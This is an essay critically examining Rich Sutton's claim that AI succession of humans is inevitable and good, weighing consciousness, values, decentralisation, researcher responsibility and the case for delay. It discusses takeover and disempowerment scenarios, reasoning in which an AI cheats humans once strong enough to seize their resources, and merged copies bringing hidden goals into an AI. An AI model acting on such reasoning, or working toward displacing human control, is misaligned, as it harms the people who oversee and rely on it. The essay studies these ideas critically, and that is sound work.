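An unconscious AI could in principle govern well, just as a thermostat can keep a family warm without feeling warmth. If AIs are conscious, though, lasting human control could be very bad for them, because their owners might mistreat them and there may be enormous numbers of them. Consciousness would therefore strengthen the case for giving AIs some power, even for someone who wants humans to survive.

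Alexander hopes that anything intelligent enough to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are. He fears that only a tiny fraction of the useful ways to process information might be conscious. Human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, for example, and current AIs have nothing like them. He would also prefer many distinct individuals to a hive mind as our successors.

His pessimistic story shows why values matter as well. A paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, kills everyone and converts the galaxy. It makes no art, builds no monuments and erases all records of human history because it can use their atoms. In the optimistic story, the successors' art is as far beyond us as James Joyce's *Ulysses* would be beyond a caveman, but it is still art. Some utilitarians would reply that art doesn't matter if the successors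 are happy. Anyone who believes that should be content with a universe of hedonium, but many people find they are not.

A successor that has good values at the handover might not keep them. Sutton told Patel that future AIs may send out copies of themselves to learn about a subject such as Indonesia, then merge what the copies learned into their own minds. He warned that this material could contain viruses or hidden goals that would change the AI that absorbed it. People might therefore examine a successor carefully and approve of it without knowing what it would want after many such mergers.

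People who lose control might still be safe and comfortable. Williams imagined benevolent aliens who are much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they painlessly remove people's prejudices and some of their customs. Williams expected humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, and thought the resisters' slogan, "Stand up for human beings", would be a proper ethical appeal. Control succession could look much like this. People who care mainly about wellbeing might approve, but those who care about running their own lives would object even if the results were pleasant.

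*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that people have often believed their goals came from a divine order, although humanity was largely setting its own goals. It also describes Way of the Future, a short-lived attempt, begun in 2015, to found a religion that would worship an AI. When believers came to dislike a commandment, their priests could reinterpret it, but an AI ruler, unlike most gods, could tell people that they had misunderstood its commands.

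The possibility of undoing a mistake is a reason to prefer control succession to experiential succession, and waiting to either. Even Sidgwick's impartial "point of view of the universe" supports some patience, because the great value of a good future is not in itself a reason to hurry. Suppose a good future would last a billion years. Waiting a century to prepare for it would shorten it by one ten-millionth. If all the years were equally valuable, the wait would be worthwhile as long as it improved the chance of a good future by more than about one in ten million. This calculation leaves out the risk that humanity destroys itself during the extra century, which could easily matter more.

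Williams then supposed that the aliens, who know human history well, conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. People who think that humans must justify themselves by principles any rational being could accept might have to agree. If they hesitated, they couldn't be sure their reluctance wasn't another prejudice. Williams thought the only question left was "Which side are you on?" Sidgwick's followers can answer that the aliens would almost certainly be wrong, because killing billions of people who want to live would be an immense loss. But they would still be letting everyone's survival depend on whether the gains outweighed the losses, which Williams refused to do.

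## What the claim permits researchers to do

Sutton gives people who build AI political as well as scientific advice. He thinks they should oppose central control of AI, let humans and AIs cooperate with nobody in overall charge, and treat some AIs as citizens. He has also founded research organisations that put part of this into practice. Believing that succession is inevitable and good would comfort anyone who does such work, but may not justify the work.

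### Cooperation without a central authority

In the abstract of his February 2026 lecture, Sutton wrote that "the politics of AI parallels the politics of people". In both, he wants people to seek decentralised cooperation, in which many parties make their own decisions and work together because they all benefit, and to avoid central control based on fear. Science already works roughly like this. No authority assigns problems to the world's chemists, but they read one another's papers and build on them.

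Sutton gave his reasons in Singapore in June 2025, when the moderator pointed out that some people want AI developed behind closed doors for safety. According to NUS News, he answered that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". He called cooperation the source of everything good in the world and thought fear could divide parties who can live together peacefully. He also warned that central authorities might take too much power and abuse it, or slow everything down.

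In the same lecture, he said that people should change the world AIs live in "instead of changing the AI". People who grow up where cooperation doesn't benefit them won't cooperate, and he expects AIs to respond to their surroundings the same way. This advice suits the agents he wants to build better than it suits today's chatbots. A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but an agent that keeps learning could discover from experience that it benefits from dealing honestly.

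Whether honest dealing is profitable depends on what each side can do to the other. Suppose an AI earns 10 a month by trading with a human firm, and each month there is a 1% chance that the trade ends for an unrelated reason. The AI can expect about 100 more months of trade, worth 1,000. If cheating the firm would gain it 100 but end the trade, it would do better to stay honest. But if it became strong enough to seize the firm and keep the whole business, it would lose nothing by cheating.

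Sutton's argument for inevitability implies that AIs will become that strong, since he expects the most intelligent agents to gain resources and power. Cooperation would then stay rational for them only if something could punish them for cheating people. Other AIs might do this, which is a good reason to want many of them instead of one. But strong parties can also cooperate at the expense of weak ones. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers peacefully agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler had a seat.

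### Slaves, citizens and copies

In 2015 Sutton warned that superintelligent AIs kept as slaves would become our adversaries. He would rather people accept that AIs will "compete and cooperate with us", as other people do.

The argument is persuasive about an AI that already exists and wants to be free. It is less useful for deciding what to build, because researchers have some influence over what an AI wants. An AI that wants to do its work isn't a slave by his definition. So the danger he describes is a reason to take great care over an AI's values, though he would rather change the world it lives in.

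If parents could raise a daughter to want nothing except to clean their house, her happiness would not excuse them. The makers of a conscious AI that wanted only to serve might deserve similar blame. But this is an objection to making such an AI, not a reason to expect it to rebel.

According to Rifat, Sutton suggested in Toronto that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools, and compared this to the way people with different goals live together. He thought the values of humans and AIs needn't match perfectly, since people's values don't match one another's perfectly either.

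People with different goals get along partly because no citizen is vastly more powerful than the rest, and none can multiply at will. Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, hopes to build an agent that runs on 20 watts. If it succeeds, one gigawatt, the supply of a very large data centre, could power 50 million of these agents, more than the population of Canada. If they were all copies of one agent with the same opinions, and each had a vote, they could win every Canadian election.

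A law could give one vote to each original and none to its copies. But the copies would soon have different experiences and could reasonably object. Sutton acknowledges in his slides that AIs would bring "greater diversity and asymmetries" than other people do, and copying is an especially awkward one. Countries could postpone this problem by granting rights a few at a time. They could forbid cruelty to conscious AIs long before letting any of them vote, much as they already protect animals.

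### Openmind and Oak Lab

Sutton co-founded the Openmind Research Institute in 2023. It is unrelated to OpenMind, the imaginary company in Hendrycks's argument about natural selection. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) quotes a planning document that grants that "every powerful technology contains the potential for abuse" but states the conviction that more far-sighted and complex intelligence will be good for the world overall.

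Donors fund the institute, and its researchers publish their results instead of claiming them as intellectual property. The Peak's *Huawei backs new Canadian AI lab* reported that the Chinese technology company Huawei was giving the institute $4.8 million. Sutton thinks openness protects against domination, and told his Singapore audience that "no country can dominate and control this research output". He was considering Singapore for the headquarters partly because some other countries require AI institutes to keep their work from particular foreigners.

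In September 2023, Sutton began working with Keen Technologies, software engineer John Carmack's company. Amii announced that their partnership would bring "greater focus and urgency" to creating artificial general intelligence. Sutton left Keen in 2026 to start Oak Lab in Toronto with Khurram Javed, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*.

According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, Oak Lab aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on about as much power as a human brain uses. Its first research post deals with a much smaller problem. Standard training methods spread the blame for an error across all of a network's weights, even if the error was only random noise. The lab's method learns which signals are predictive and gives credit only to those.

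Sutton and Javed described their plans at length to Sequoia Capital without discussing safety, apart from Sutton's denial that humans would become irrelevant. But Sutton's biggest ambition, a mind that keeps training itself and still stays coherent, matters a great deal for safety. He said that developers get a language model's knowledge right during training and then freeze it. They can test a frozen model before release, but somebody would have to keep checking an Oak Lab agent for as long as people used it.

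### "It will happen anyway"

A researcher might reason that succession is coming whatever she does, so her part makes no difference. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, published in Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*. In his example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover objects that a hired killer could use the same defence, since somebody will always take that job too.

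Inevitability doesn't make the excuse any better. Everyone dies eventually, but a murderer still affects when and how his victim dies. Similarly, even if succession is certain, researchers can affect when it comes and what the successors are like.

Suppose 10,000 researchers each bring superintelligence forward by one hour. Each can truthfully say that it would have come at almost the same time without her. But together they bring it forward by 10,000 hours, or about 417 days. That is enough time for a legislature to pass a law, or for the leading laboratories to fix the weak security that Christiano worries about.

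Glover illustrates this kind of case with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch. The next week they plan another raid, but some of them have moral doubts. Each plate holds 100 beans, so each bandit takes just one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers all go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit's share of the harm is a fraction of the total and not zero, which he calls the principle of divisibility. By this principle, each researcher is responsible for one ten-thousandth of whatever results from the 417 days.

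Even a small contribution may matter a lot. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College course notes on Glover's paper, explains what he calls a size illusion: people think their contribution is trivial because the whole problem is so large. If succession killed everyone, and it came an hour earlier, 8.2 billion people would each lose an hour. Together they would lose more than 900,000 years of life, or about 11,700 lifetimes of 80 years.

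The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a grimmer example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of a thousand torturers used to inflict severe pain on his own victim by turning a switch a thousand times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. No torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse, but the victims suffer as much as before. Parfit thought it obvious that the torturers still act very wrongly.

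The researcher may have a better excuse than the torturers if someone else would take her place. If her replacement would bring the date forward by 54 minutes, her decision to take the job makes a difference of only six minutes. Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he accepts that an act that truly made no difference, even indirectly, would not be wrong. Parfit disagrees. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, neither person makes a difference to whether he dies, but both act wrongly because together they kill him. Similarly, two laboratories that would have built the same dangerous machine on the same day couldn't excuse themselves by saying that the other would have built it anyway.

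Sutton has potential replacements. David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, also wants to build a system that learns everything from its own experience, as its investors Huang and Lin explain in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. But Javed told Sequoia Capital that he sees no other research group that even believes Oak Lab's kind of energy efficiency is possible, and that the large laboratories are too committed to their products to try. If so, he and Sutton can't use the excuse that someone else would soon do the same work, which is weakest for the most original researchers.

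Glover also considers the side effects of refusing. Someone who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful work and criticise weapons research without seeming a hypocrite. Her refusal may make the research a little less respectable among her colleagues. He notes that a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell would matter far more than one by an obscure scientist. A Turing Award winner's position is closer to Russell's. But Glover doesn't think side effects always settle the question. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might have stronger reasons to take the job than to refuse it.

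Some side effects grow, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover calls these spirals, and they can also help a good cause. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. One signature would barely change the total, but the early ones may have made it easier for others to sign.

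The excuse also has an unwelcome consequence for anyone who thinks succession is good. Parfit imagines that you can save one person's life or another person's arm, and that somebody else will certainly save the life if you don't. You should save the arm, because your saving the life would benefit nobody. By the same reasoning, if others will bring about a good succession anyway, a researcher does no good by joining them and should find something useful that nobody else will do. It is also hard to see what she should be proud of. If the work is urgent, the date of succession must matter, so she can't dismiss her effect on that date.

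### "It is good, so sooner is better"

According to a summary by galtay, Sutton opened his keynote at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference by saying that superintelligent agents are coming and will be good for the world. He added that the biggest bottleneck is inadequate learning algorithms. An audience of researchers could easily take this as a reason to improve those algorithms as fast as they can.

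The best argument for haste is that people die during any delay. About 62 million people die every year, and a superintelligence might have saved many of them. If we make the very generous assumption that it would prevent every death from the day it arrived, then about 71 million people would die because of a 417-day wait.

Suppose there is also some chance that superintelligence kills all 8.2 billion people. Counting only people now alive, waiting 417 days saves more lives than it costs if it lowers that chance by more than:

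71 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.9 percentage points

In a large survey of AI researchers in late 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Respondents were estimating how likely this was, not saying whether they would welcome it. If the risk of everyone dying were 5%, cutting it to 4% would justify the wait.

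The threshold depends on the assumptions. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths at first, a reduction of 0.09 points would be enough. The threshold would be lower still if the calculation included future generations. It would be higher if waiting exposed people to other dangers that superintelligence would remove. For example, a 0.1% yearly chance of a war that killed everyone would raise the original threshold from about 0.9 to about 1 point.

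If an hour of one researcher's work adds one in a million to the chance that everyone dies, it causes 8,200 deaths on average. The most lives that hour could save, if superintelligence ended all deaths, is about 7,100. The threshold at which the two are equal is therefore an added risk of a little under one in a million. Parfit wrote that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but that a nuclear engineer should think about the same chance of killing a million.

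So the value of haste depends mainly on how much people would achieve with more time. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the odds at roughly 25–30% that countries will agree on limits, verify them by monitoring hardware, and choose the values of superintelligent AIs democratically. He expects the default path to end in human extinction. Agreeing on limits, verifying them, and choosing values democratically all take time, and nobody yet knows how to specify an AI's values.

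On the other hand, people might waste the extra time. Careful laboratories might also slow down while reckless ones caught up, and computing would get cheaper in the meantime, so progress could be more sudden when it resumed. These are good reasons to care about who slows down and what they do with the time, but they don't make speed good in itself. Even someone who is sure the transition will go well has reason to want the safety checks finished first.

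### "Control is wrong, so safety rules are wrong"

Sutton risks grouping together three activities that a person could judge separately when he links calls for safety with calls for central control. A central authority could directly control what AIs do. A legislature could regulate developers without controlling their AIs, just as a government can require car companies to pass crash tests without driving anyone's car. Developers could shape an AI's values so that it behaves well without anyone directing it.

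Sutton's warning about abuse of power applies most strongly to direct central control. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A government with an obedient superintelligence would not have to persuade anyone, and it could make itself very hard to remove. Safety researchers who learned only how to make AIs obedient would make this easier.

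*Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* describes a conflict, especially over regulation, between people who fear concentrated power and people who fear uncontrolled AI. It predicts that governments will take control of advanced AI before it becomes superintelligent, by telling its creators that national security requires it. If that is right, opposing regulation won't prevent central control of AI. A free market might not prevent it either, because the companies with the largest data centres have a big advantage.

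The warning is partly right about laws for developers. A giant company could easily pay $10 million for a licence, but that price could close a laboratory like Oak Lab, which plans to start with a very small team. Badly written rules could leave fewer organisations in control of AI. Legislators can reduce this danger by exempting small and weak systems. Other laws spread power out. Competition law can break up a monopoly, and liability law lets injured people sue without asking a ministry to act for them.

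Shaping an AI's values can protect people against central power. An AI will refuse a ruler's order to fire on a crowd only if it cares about something besides obeying the ruler. Sutton asked in Toronto who should have the authority to define an AI's goals. This is a fair question, since a single company that chose every AI's values would itself be a central authority. But that is a reason for several developers to shape those values under public scrutiny, rather than for all of them to neglect doing so.

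### Who has agreed?

Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". The public has not agreed to such change so far. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion.

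In an April 2025 report, the Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign, found that 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. Neither survey asked whether people would accept succession. But if most people are wary of AI as a tool, researchers can't assume they would accept it as a successor.

Even a large majority in a poll could not consent for everyone else. Democracies often override minorities, for instance when they raise taxes, and the minority accepts this partly because it may win the next election and lower them again. If succession were permanent, the minority would have no chance to reverse it. Supporters of haste can reply that people with fatal diseases never consented to delay. These patients have a strong claim to faster medical research, but it isn't clear that this gives anyone a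 right to risk the lives of people who are well.

Decentralised change can also happen to people without their agreement. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours that society might come to think it irresponsible to spend resources on a "legacy human" when the same resources could support perhaps millions of more sympathetic virtual beings. Even if every sale and vote that led to this were free, the person who lost those resources might have agreed to none of them.

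Openmind's policy of publishing everything raises the same difficulty. Openness stops one company or country from owning the results, which removes one way of imposing the future on others. But nobody can take back a published method. If each organisation able to build a dangerous AI independently has a 1% chance each year of doing so recklessly, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 5% with five such organisations and over 99% with 500.

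The cost of computing currently keeps the number of builders small, even when methods are public. Oak Lab hopes to remove that obstacle. Sutton estimated in the Sequoia interview that if 20 watts is to be enough in ten years, 2,000 watts, about what an electric kettle uses, should be enough today. Javed thought the right algorithm could need even less. If the lab succeeds and the method becomes public, a country that voted unanimously against superintelligence could still have to live with a system someone built in a garage abroad.

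Most results, such as a better way to ignore noise, are nowhere near that dangerous. A researcher who took Sutton's condition seriously could keep publishing these, along with anything that makes AIs easier to understand. If a method made AIs far more capable, she could hold it back until elected governments had had a chance to object. Sutton would probably regard holding it back as a step towards central control, but by publishing it at once she would be making the choice for everyone.
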